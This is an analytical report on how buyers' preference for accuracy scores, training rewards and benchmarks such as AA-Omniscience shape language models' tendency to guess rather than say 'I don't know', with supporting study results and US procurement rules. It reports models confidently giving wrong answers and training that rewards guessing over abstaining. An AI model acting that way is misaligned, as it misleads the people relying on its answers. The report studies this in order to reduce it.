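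For other work, a three-month pilot may end before anyone discovers the first serious error. A badly drafted contract clause may do no harm until a dispute years later, and a company may never learn that an applicant it rejected would have been excellent. For such work, the buyer can test the models on past cases with known outcomes, such as scans with a confirmed diagnosis, and have reviewers score the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The buyer should also decide which answers to check before anyone reads them, because reviewers who choose for themselves may skip the confident ones.

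## How buyers' choices reach the training of the next model

Buyers can affect the next model only by changing what the vendor does. Suppose a vendor loses several contracts to a rival whose model has a higher accuracy score. The vendor's managers set a target of beating that score, and its researchers look for data and training methods that will help. During training, an algorithm rewards the model for right answers. The vendor then releases whichever finished version scores highest.

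The evidence is much better for the later steps than for the first.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Sales or usage affect the vendor's targets | Mostly inferred |
| Targets affect the choice of data and methods | Described in general terms by researchers from OpenAI |
| The training reward gives nothing for abstaining | Documented for a common type of training |
| The reward changes how often the model guesses | Shown in experiments on small models |
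| Scores affect which version the vendor releases | Described in general terms by the same researchers |

### From sales to targets

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work or used to work at OpenAI, write that reducing hallucination often lowers accuracy, "which impedes adoption". They probably mean adoption by developers rather than customers, because the same passage discusses how developers judge techniques for reducing hallucination, and the experiment that follows tests whether developers would adopt one. They also write that evaluations inform which models are deployed, but they don't say whether customers' interest in the scores is the reason.

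Vendors probably respond to lost sales, but revenue alone is a poor guide to what they should fix. One customer may leave because the model invented a fact and another because it kept saying "I don't know", and both appear in the accounts as lost revenue. Vendors learn more from a lost tender if the buyer explains how it scored the bids. If accuracy decided the result, they would know to raise the model's accuracy score.

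Users can also influence training without affecting any sale, because raters dislike hedging and reward models trained on their ratings can penalise it. The raters may not be customers. If they are the main source of the pressure towards overconfidence, new procurement rules will do little to reduce it.

Vendors can also train models to do things the scores don't reward. Ravikumar acknowledges that training aimed at honesty has measurably improved abstention at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, even though the main benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining. Google's hallucination rate also fell later, in 2026. Customers tired of wrong answers may have prompted this work, but so may concern for reputation or the researchers' own standards. Ravikumar still considers benchmark reform necessary, but would withdraw that claim if training alone brought errors below 10% on a suitable test of unanswerable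 questions.

### Training rewards and selection among finished models

A model's training can favour guessing, and so can the choice between trained models.

The first is easiest to see in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train models on maths and other problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem several times and a program checks the results. One widely used version makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. For example, suppose a model attempts a question eight times and gives two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know". The table shows how far each response's reward is above or below the average.

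| Reward scheme | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a right answer, 0 for anything else | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| The same, but −1 for a wrong answer | +1.375 | −0.625 | +0.375 |

Under the first scheme, training discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer. Under the second, it encourages abstaining on this question, though less than answering correctly. If none of the eight attempts is right, the first scheme gives them all zero, so the model has no difference to learn from. The pressure against abstaining under the first scheme therefore comes from questions the model sometimes gets right.

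The resulting habit can spread to other work. Ravikumar cites experiments in which training on GSM8K maths problems made models more likely to invent the use of software tools, although the training involved no tools. Ravikumar also cites a study in which training for reasoning made models 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer when they should, but this figure comes from only two pairs of models.

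Choosing among finished models does not change their weights. Ravikumar illustrates this by rescoring published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024, which changes the models' ranking but not their answers. GPT-4o came second on accuracy, with 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it fell to sixth, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which attempted only a quarter of the questions. OpenAI's o1-preview came first both on accuracy and with a penalty of 1, but with a penalty of 2 the top model was Claude 3 Sonnet, which got 5.7% right and 19.3% wrong. A buyer choosing the top model would therefore have switched only at the higher penalty.

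According to Ravikumar, changing how a benchmark scores answers affects the ranking of released models, but affects the training signal only if developers also train on that benchmark. Kalai and colleagues suggest that developers also choose data and methods by the scores they produce. If so, a benchmark could shape training even if none of its questions appeared in the training data. Ravikumar describes selection by leaderboards, so buyers would add to it only if their purchases gave vendors another reason to care about the ranking.

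### Rewarding "I don't know"

Neither process could do much about guessing if it were a fixed trait. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a different training reward would change it. They trained two small open models, Qwen-3-4B and Granite-3.3-2B, on about 8,000 questions. In the main experiment, the questions came from medical entrance exams and had four possible answers plus "I don't know". A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer lost 1, while the reward for abstaining varied between runs.

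If a model scores *r* for abstaining, answering gives it a higher expected score when its chance of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2. The table gives this break-even point and the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even chance | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained | Granite: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 |
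| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

Both models abstained more as the reward for abstaining rose. At a reward of −0.5, a blind guess among four options scored as well on average as abstaining, and neither model abstained. Granite was right less than half the time before training, so once the break-even accuracy reached 50%, never answering scored better than always answering. Granite still answered about a fifth of the questions at that point and got most of those right, but at a reward of 0.3 it stopped answering altogether.

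Jha and colleagues seem generous in concluding that moderate rewards for abstaining reduce errors "without severe accuracy degradation" on multiple-choice questions. Compared with the untrained model, the most cautious version of Qwen gave 17 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, but also 17 fewer right ones. This is a good trade only for a buyer who thinks a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a right answer does good. The test set had only about 100 questions, so most of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the fall in Qwen's error rate from 27% to 10% is probably real.

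Anyone choosing among the four trained versions of Qwen by accuracy would pick the one that never abstained and made the most errors, and would reject a careful version that training had also produced.

Rewards alone failed to teach Granite to abstain on a set of open-ended maths problems. Before training, it abstained on only 0.03% of them, so the algorithm had almost no abstentions to reinforce. After training with a reward of −0.25, it never abstained. Jha and colleagues then showed the model examples in which "I don't know" was the answer to a random 30% of the questions. After further reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of the problems. Its error rate was 26%, down from 54% before any training, and its accuracy fell from 46% to 35%. A vendor whose model has almost stopped saying "I don't know" may likewise need to teach it to abstain again before rewards can have any effect.

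### Warnings and training penalties

Telling a model that wrong answers carry a heavy penalty is much cheaper than retraining it. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tried this with 11 leading models on maths, medical and science questions. They allowed the models to abstain and stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for each wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time and wrong 10% averages 0.4 points per question at a penalty of 5, but −9.1 at a penalty of 100, which is far worse than if it had answered nothing.

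Mohamadi and colleagues put the penalty into training instead, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost a fixed number of points, which they varied between models. They first trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the test puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, the error rate fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 60% of the harder puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

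The model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles after about 80 steps. By step 300 it abstained on only 10% of them, while still declining more than 95% of the hard ones. A vendor that stopped training too early could wrongly conclude that the penalty had made the model useless.

The method also worked on competition maths problems with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, though the separation between good and bad answers was less clean.

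| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost 0 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | About 6% |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

Raising the penalty for wrong answers from 0 to 1 avoided about five wrong answers for each right answer lost. Raising it from 1 to 10 lost about seven right answers for each further wrong answer avoided. Most buyers would probably accept the first trade-off, but the second makes sense only where errors are very damaging.

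A vendor may be able to reduce errors without lowering its accuracy score. Mohamadi and colleagues used four models, all trained with penalties. They gave each maths problem to the most cautious model first, and passed it to a less cautious one only if the first abstained. This system got 88.5% of problems right and 6.9% wrong. Its accuracy was practically the same as that of a model trained without a penalty, but it made 40% fewer errors and used only about 1.5 model calls per problem. A vendor interested only in accuracy could still do better by asking the no-penalty model 16 times and taking the most common answer, which was right 91.1% of the time.

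Training one model to adjust to whatever penalty the user states was less successful. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 points for models trained separately. Until this kind of training improves, a vendor selling one model to everybody has to choose a default level of caution. Customers could strongly influence that choice, but neither training study tested this, because the researchers set the rewards themselves.

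### Can better scoring overcome the architecture?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that changing the incentives can't cure hallucination because it comes from the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. A transformer continues a text using patterns it learned from other text. It has no built-in way to check a claim against the world, so when it has seen little about a subject, it produces something that only fits the pattern. The probabilities it calculates reflect how usual a continuation is, not how likely it is to be true. On this view, rewards can teach a model to say "I don't know", but not to recognise when it doesn't know.

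Their remedy is a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and makes the system abstain if the check fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their own tests. OpenAI disagrees about the model itself and argues that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

The disagreement depends on whether a model can abstain mainly on the questions it would get wrong. If it couldn't, abstaining more often would remove right and wrong answers in proportion, and the share of its answers that were right would stay the same. In the penalty experiments, that share rose from 84% to more than 99% on the logic puzzles and from 88.6% to 95.8% on the maths problems, so the models had some usable information about their own errors.

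Models may only have learned which kinds of question are hard, which would help less on unfamiliar subjects. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) addresses this possibility. Models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then saw the same questions again with the option to abstain. After controlling for each question's difficulty, the paper attributed the decision to abstain to the model's confidence in its answer.

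Another test is to warn models about penalties, which changes the incentive without changing the architecture or the weights. Kalai and colleagues tested four models on SimpleQA and found that they abstained more as the stated threshold rose "in all cases but one". The instructions at 50%, 75% and 90% differed only in the numbers, so the models were responding to more than permission to abstain. This counts against the claim that models can't use uncertainty to decide when to abstain, although all four still answered too often.

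By contrast, the 11 models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested hardly reacted to penalties of up to 100. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), average scores fell sharply below zero as the stated penalty rose, especially on difficult questions. Telling the models to use their confidence to avoid the penalty didn't help. The experiments used different models and questions, so it isn't clear why the four models on SimpleQA did better. The choice between stating a penalty and offering credit for abstaining is probably not the main reason, since Kalai and colleagues got similar results with both in a small comparison.

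Models can also abstain more because of how the prompt is worded. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tested 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a 75% threshold. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point.

Further training in the same study gave some support to Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument. One model, OLMo 3 7B, learned from examples to abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%. At an unfamiliar threshold of 75%, it answered only 1% of the questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to more than 93%. Such a large change suggests that the model had partly learned to associate abstention with particular wording. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, so the failure doesn't apply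 to every transformer.

The small models' judgements of their own answers were still useful when a separate program decided which answers to keep. The researcher asked each model whether its answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the response into a probability, and kept only answers with a probability above 50%. On average, this kept 46% of the answers, of which 71% were right. When the models had to answer everything, they got between 35% and 61% right. But when the conversion was based on one set of questions and tested on another, the system sometimes did worse than abstaining every time. A buyer would therefore need to check such a system on questions like those the buyer plans to ask.

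Theoretical limits on what models can do don't necessarily count against rewarding abstention. Ravikumar cites a proof that any system that always answers and treats reworded versions of a question consistently must hallucinate infinitely often on some types of problem, including basic arithmetic. A system can avoid this if it is able to say "I don't know". Ravikumar doesn't claim that current models are consistent enough for the proof to apply to them directly.

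Ackermann and Emanuilov are probably right that better scoring won't eliminate hallucination, but they accept that incentives can make it less frequent, which would also benefit buyers. Their own remedy, an external checker that blocks doubtful answers, depends on incentives too. A vendor has to pay for the checker and keep its facts up to date, but gains no points under accuracy scoring for the answers it blocks. Customers who buy on accuracy therefore discourage vendors from adding the checker as well as from training the model to abstain.

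## Whether the winning models are more overconfident, and how strong the pressure is

If buying by accuracy favours models that guess, the most accurate models should tend to be the ones that guess most. Gemini 3 Pro fitted this prediction when Google released it in November 2025. It got 53% of the questions right on Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience benchmark, 14 points more than any earlier model, and had a hallucination rate of 88%. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Google's previous flagship had the same hallucination rate, so the new model knew more but was still as prone to guessing. By December 2026, however, the most accurate model had a hallucination rate of about 57%, and one of Google's models had reached 4%.

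### How AA-Omniscience works

An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 writes the questions from academic and industry sources, and drops any that are ambiguous or too easy for leading models. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. A second model marks the responses. Under the marking scheme in *AA-Omniscience*, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is wrong, and a reply that the figure needs checking in a reliable table is an abstention.

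Models answer from memory, without web search or documents. Their instructions are to say when they don't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The instructions don't state a penalty, so this isn't quite an open rubric, but a model that guesses still goes against them. The net score sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1. A program that always abstained would have scored 0, enough for fourth place among the first 36 models. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

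Gemini 3 Pro failed to give the right answer to 47% of the questions. Its hallucination rate of 88% is the share of those questions that it answered wrongly, so it gave wrong answers to about 41% of all the questions. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. That can't be right, because the article also reports 54% accuracy for the model, and the two shares would add up to 142%. The 41% applies only to questions chosen for their difficulty, and everyday use would produce far fewer errors.

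### The most accurate model at five dates

The table shows the model with the highest accuracy at each point in time. From April onwards, the error rate is the accuracy minus the net score, and the hallucination rate is the error rate divided by the share of questions not answered correctly. Some figures may be off by a point or more because of rounding.

| Date | Most accurate model | Accuracy | Net score | Error rate | Hallucination rate |
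|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 13 | 41% | 88% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 16 | 40% | 91% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |
| December 2026 (new questions) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |

In December, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model, an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is about 57% of the 21% it didn't get right, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding. The model still gave a wrong answer more than half the time when it didn't have the right one, but far less often than the leader of a year earlier.

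Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate in December, 4%. Its net score wasn't among the top three, the lowest of which was 64, so its accuracy was at most about 66%. A buyer going by accuracy would choose Fable 5.2, and so would one who thinks a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, Fable 5.2 would score −29, worse than a program that always abstained, while Gemini 4 Carbon would score above zero as long as its accuracy was over about 27%. The better purchase therefore depends on how heavily the buyer penalises wrong answers.

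In March 2026, accuracy was a much worse guide. Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February at the same price as Gemini 3 Pro. The older model still had higher accuracy in the March *AA-Omniscience* results, at 55.9% to 55.3%, but its hallucination rate was 91%, compared with 50% for the newer model. On 6,000 questions, the older model gave 39 more right answers and about 1,070 more wrong ones. A buyer who subtracted even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer should have preferred the newer model, much as with o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini.

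This pair also counts against the idea that vendors preserve whatever wins on accuracy. Google replaced the most accurate model on the market with a similarly accurate one that guessed far less. The hallucination rate fell by 38 points from the figure published in November, or by 41 from the slightly higher figure Artificial Analysis gave for the same model in March. Since accuracy barely changed, extra knowledge can't explain the fall.

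### Why hallucination rates are hard to compare

Most of the other comparisons are harder to interpret, because the hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, and better models are left with fewer and harder ones. Suppose a model gets 20 questions out of 100 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 60. Its hallucination rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%. If its successor learns the answers to 40 of the 60 unanswered questions and otherwise behaves identically, the rate doubles to 20 out of 40, or 50%, even though the number of wrong answers is unchanged.

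Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% and a hallucination rate of 48%, so it was wrong on about 31% of the questions. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 46% and a hallucination rate of 61%, but it was wrong on only about 33% of the questions. Most of the new right answers seem to have replaced abstentions. Anthropic's flagship had mainly become more knowledgeable, but a buyer who saw only the hallucination rates would think it had become much less careful.

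A model's tendency to guess can also change with how long it reasons before answering, which customers can choose for many models. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was switched from medium to the highest effort, its accuracy rose from 38% to 44% and its hallucination rate rose from 61% to 80%. It gave six more right answers per hundred questions and seven more wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.6's hallucination rate instead fell from 76% without extended reasoning to 61% at maximum effort. A company may therefore choose a model based on its score at one setting and then run it at a cheaper setting with a different tendency to guess.

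Artificial Analysis also released a new version of the test, version 1.1, in October 2026. It has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, along with 600 that it had published. It added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or contained errors. Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, and most models score lower on the new one.

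Removing a question that a model answered correctly lowers its accuracy but leaves its hallucination rate unchanged, because that rate excludes correctly answered questions. Adding or correcting questions can move the rate in either direction. Some of the fall in the hallucination rate from 73% in September to 57% in December may therefore come from changes to the questions rather than to the models.

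In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) also switched to GPT-5.6 Luna to mark the responses, and most models' scores on its overall index changed by less than a point. Several models' accuracy had already risen by two or three points between November and March, although their names hadn't changed. Small changes in these figures are therefore weak evidence, but the fall from 88% to 50% between two Google models, measured on the same questions, is far too large to dismiss for that reason.

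### An estimate of the pressure

The American population geneticist George Price devised an equation for measuring how much selection changes the average of a trait. In its simplest form, the change equals the covariance between each model's market share and its trait, divided by the average share:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here *w* is a model's share of the market, *z* is its hallucination rate and a bar marks an average. The covariance is positive if models with larger shares tend to have higher hallucination rates. If share and hallucination rate are uncorrelated, the covariance is zero and selection doesn't change the average hallucination rate.

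The estimate below uses five models from November 2025. The Decoder gives one of them, GPT-5.1, an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, but *AA-Omniscience* gives those figures for GPT-5. They can't be right for GPT-5.1, because they imply a net score of about −10 and its score was above zero. The March results confirm this, with hallucination rates of 82% for GPT-5 and 51% for GPT-5.1. The *AA-Omniscience* launch announcement gives Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate as both 28% and 26%. The table uses 26%, which agrees with the paper.

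| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Error rate | Share if proportional to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 41% | 29% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 21% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 21% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 20% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 9% |

If all five models had equal market shares, the average hallucination rate would be 61.4%. Making shares proportional to accuracy raises that average by 6.7 percentage points, which is the covariance between share and hallucination rate (1.34 points) divided by the average share (0.2). The next table compares this with a market where every buyer chooses the most accurate model.

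| How buyers choose | Average hallucination rate | Change | Average error rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 61.4% | – | 36.5% | – |
| In proportion to accuracy | 68.1% | +6.7 | 38.8% | +2.3 |
| Everyone takes the top scorer | 88.0% | +26.6 | 41.4% | +4.9 |

These figures are illustrative, because nobody has published the five models' sales. OpenRouter's usage figures suggest that demand there responds more steeply to capability than in the middle row, while customers tied to one supplier may hardly respond at all.

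The change in the error rate is much smaller than the change in the hallucination rate, and probably matters more to buyers. Even if everyone chose Gemini 3 Pro, they would get only about five more wrong answers per hundred hard questions than with equal shares, and 16 more right ones. In this example, an accuracy-driven market would do serious damage only if wrong answers were several times as harmful as right answers are useful. When wrong answers are penalised that heavily, none of the five models scores above zero, so a buyer would do better not to rely on any of them to answer from memory alone.

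The result also depends heavily on Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small, cheap model that has both the lowest accuracy and the lowest hallucination rate. Without it, choosing in proportion to accuracy raises the average hallucination rate by only 1.9 points and the error rate by 0.3. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 lowers the averages but barely changes the rise in the hallucination rate, which is then 6.4 points.

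The link between accuracy and guessing is even weaker across the wider market. In the detailed March results, which covered more than 200 models and settings, the ten models with the highest hallucination rates all had accuracy below 24%. The highest rate was 99%, for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that got 8% of the questions right. The ten models with the lowest rates were also weak, all with accuracy below 29%. Buying by accuracy would therefore steer customers away from many of the models with the highest hallucination rates, as well as some of those with the lowest.

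### What happened when vendors replaced their models

The simple form of the equation assumes that each model's successor has the same hallucination rate as the model it replaces. The full equation adds the average change in that rate from each model to its successor, weighted by market share. By March 2026, three of the five models had newer versions. The rate for Google's flagship had fallen from 88% to 50%, OpenAI's had fallen from 81% to 80% with GPT-5.2, and Anthropic's had risen from 48% to 61%. The rates for Grok 4 and Claude 4.5 Haiku had stayed about the same.

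Weighted by the accuracy-based shares, the new versions lowered the average by 8.7 points. Selection had added 6.7 points, so the net fall was about two. Almost all of the 8.7-point reduction came from one decision at Google. In this example, within about four months, a single vendor's retraining outweighed the effect of every customer preferring accuracy.

The result for the most accurate model also changed. With the newer versions and without Gemini 3 Pro, the market's hallucination rate would have been 50% if every buyer had chosen the most accurate model, six points below the average for equal market shares. With Gemini 3 Pro still on the list, every buyer would have chosen it for a lead of less than one point in accuracy, and the rate would have been 91%. An estimate that assumes everyone buys the most accurate model therefore depends entirely on which model that is.

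The five models can't show what effect buyers had on Google's decision. Customers may have complained about Gemini 3 Pro's invented answers, in which case demand was pushing hallucination rates down. Google may equally have acted for its own reasons. The calculation shows only that a preference of this size for accuracy is easy to overcome.

### Did publishing the hallucination rate bring it down?

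Artificial Analysis launched the AA-Omniscience benchmark on 16 November 2025 and added it to its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, in January 2026. The Decoder reported that the new version of the index dropped three older tests to make room for AA-Omniscience and others. Two of the dropped tests, MMLU-Pro and AIME 2025, gave no credit for "I don't know". Gemini 3.1 Pro came out about six weeks after the index changed. The timing fits the idea that publication gave Google a reason to reduce guessing. Six weeks is short for retraining, testing and releasing a flagship model, but Google had three months if it reacted to the benchmark's launch.

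The index gives vendors a real incentive. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised it in June, accuracy on the benchmark made up 8% of the total and the "non-hallucination rate" (100% minus the hallucination rate) made up 4%. The shares are now 10% and 5%. The effect on a model like Claude Fable 5.2 is quite different from what this two-to-one weighting towards accuracy suggests.

| Change on one question in every hundred | Effect on Fable 5.2's index score |
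|---|---|
| Wrong answer becomes "I don't know" | +0.24 |
| Wrong answer becomes right | +0.21 |
| "I don't know" becomes right | −0.04 |

The index falls slightly in the last row because of how the hallucination rate is defined. If the model correctly answers a question on which it used to abstain, its 12 wrong answers per hundred questions are divided by 20 failures instead of 21. Its hallucination rate rises from 57% to 60%, which lowers the index slightly more than the extra right answer raises it. For very accurate models, replacing errors with abstentions therefore raises the index more than learning the answers does. If Fable 5.2 abstained whenever it would otherwise be wrong, its index score would rise by almost three points, about the same as its lead over GPT-6.2 Astra.

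Vendors have commercial reasons to care about such differences. Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions to AI laboratories and offers to support their product launches with performance figures and "independent validation". A laboratory that plans to advertise its rank presumably knows how the ranking works. The other tests in the index partly have the opposite effect, since Humanity's Last Exam, which also counts for 10%, still gives no credit for abstaining.

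However, hallucination rates had already started to fall before the benchmark launched. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 a week before the launch. It gave about three fewer right answers per hundred questions than GPT-5 and 17 fewer wrong ones, so OpenAI had accepted lower accuracy on these questions before the published ranking could influence it. Anthropic's models also had low hallucination rates when Artificial Analysis first tested them.

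Hallucination rates didn't fall steadily after the benchmark was published either. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, went back up to 80% at the model's highest setting. GPT-5.5's rate was about 86% in the *AA-Omniscience* results for April 2026, three months after the benchmark joined the index. OpenAI's rate had fallen a lot by the September results, in which GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, 44. Its accuracy wasn't in the top three, so its hallucination rate can't have been above about 64%. If the index was the main cause, it affected Google within weeks and OpenAI only after several months.

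Google probably didn't need the improvement to take first place. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57 on the index, four points above its nearest rival. At the June weights, a 41-point fall in the hallucination rate adds only about 1.6 points. The article also says Google didn't disclose its training methods, so outsiders can't check whether the company changed its rewards, data or instructions to the model.

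Memorising the answers to the 600 published questions can be ruled out as the main cause, because it would have raised accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was slightly lower than its predecessor's. Google could still have used those questions to train the model to abstain, which is close to the use Artificial Analysis intended when it released them to help laboratories build more reliable models.

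Most plausibly, vendors had already begun to work on the problem, and the published measure then helped. Research on rewarding abstention, complaints from customers and competition from Anthropic's more cautious models could each have contributed. A vendor's internal records or a natural experiment could separate these causes. If Artificial Analysis dropped the hallucination rate from its index but kept publishing it separately, the next generation of models would show how much the ranking had mattered.

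A model can become better at declining obscure questions without making fewer mistakes in longer, everyday answers. GPT-5.1 had a much lower hallucination rate on this benchmark than GPT-5 or GPT-5.2, but it made the most incorrect claims of the three in OpenAI's own test with prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

### Confidence in agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software and searching the web, provide a separate test. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over about two years. Its current version covers 15 models, up to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which the same team sent to the US standards agency, describes 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs.

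The agents attempted 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. Each agent repeated every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made some software tools fail and changed the data format. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. They combined the results into a reliability score covering consistency, robustness to these changes and how well confidence predicted success.

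Reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy, improving moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. The models from all three companies had similar scores, which Rabanser and colleagues interpret as a problem for the whole industry. A buyer who chose a newer agent for its higher accuracy would usually have got a more capable agent, but often not a more predictable one.

The findings on overconfidence are more encouraging, because calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. If selection for accuracy were making models steadily more overconfident, the gap between their stated confidence and their actual success should have widened, but it narrowed. Hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience later improved too.

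But even a well-calibrated agent may be unable to pick out its own failures, for example if it states the same confidence for every task. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks, but on GAIA it didn't improve noticeably and got worse in some of the newest models.

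The study has limits as evidence about purchasing. It used only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each. Agents reported their confidence after finishing the work, and got no credit for declining a task. OpenAI and Google supplied computing credits, although the results don't obviously favour either company.

### When the answer key is wrong

Errors in the airline tasks also made overconfidence harder to measure. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set with the 26 sound tasks, the agents' measured predictability was better on the sound tasks in almost every case, with the largest gains in calibration.

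Suppose an agent gets 90% of its tasks right and states 90% confidence each time. If the answer key is wrong for a fifth of the tasks, the marker will reject the agent's correct work on those tasks. Its measured success rate falls to 72%, and a perfectly calibrated agent appears 18 points overconfident.

The same fault would distort hallucination rates, especially for the most accurate models, because correct answers marked wrong make up a larger share of their recorded errors. If three of Claude Fable 5.2's 12 wrong answers per hundred were right, its hallucination rate would be 50% instead of 57%. The same correction would lower Claude 4.5 Haiku's November rate only from 26% to about 23%. As models approach the limit of a benchmark, a growing share of their apparent overconfidence may therefore come from mistakes by the people and programs that wrote the benchmark's answers.

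## Procurement rules, contracts and liability

Governments buy AI under written rules, so a rule that counted wrong answers against a model could offset some of the pressure towards overconfidence from accuracy scores. The United States took a first step towards such a rule in July 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI". The order set two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy: ideological neutrality and "truth-seeking", which includes a duty to admit uncertainty.

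The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into purchasing rules that December. Its memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires agencies to write both principles into new contracts for language models. The Department of Energy's letter *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) gives the department's contracting staff a clause to insert. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for use across the government, has drafted its own clause, which the law firm Venable summarises in *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026).

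| Document | Status | Wording on uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| OMB's memo | In force until December 2027 | Models "shall acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory" |
| Department of Energy's clause | In use since May 2026 | "factual, grounded, and accurate outputs with documented limitations" |
| GSA's clause, as quoted by Venable | Revised draft, June 2026 | Same as OMB's, with "must" for "shall" |

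OMB's wording fits questions where the evidence itself is incomplete, such as a disputed death toll or an unsettled medical question. It is a poor fit when reliable information exists but the model hasn't learned it, as with an obscure person's birthday. Most wrong answers on SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience probably come from such gaps in the model's knowledge, since those benchmarks use questions with known answers. An agency could argue that the information available to the model was incomplete, or rely on the memo's separate requirement that models be truthful when users ask for facts. But no model is always truthful, and OMB doesn't set an error rate at which a model fails.

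### What a vendor has to hand over

Agencies must ask for an acceptable use policy, guides for users, a way for users to report bad outputs, and a model, system or data card. OMB notes that these cards often include benchmark scores but does not specify which benchmarks or measures. A card containing only accuracy scores would apparently meet the requirement.

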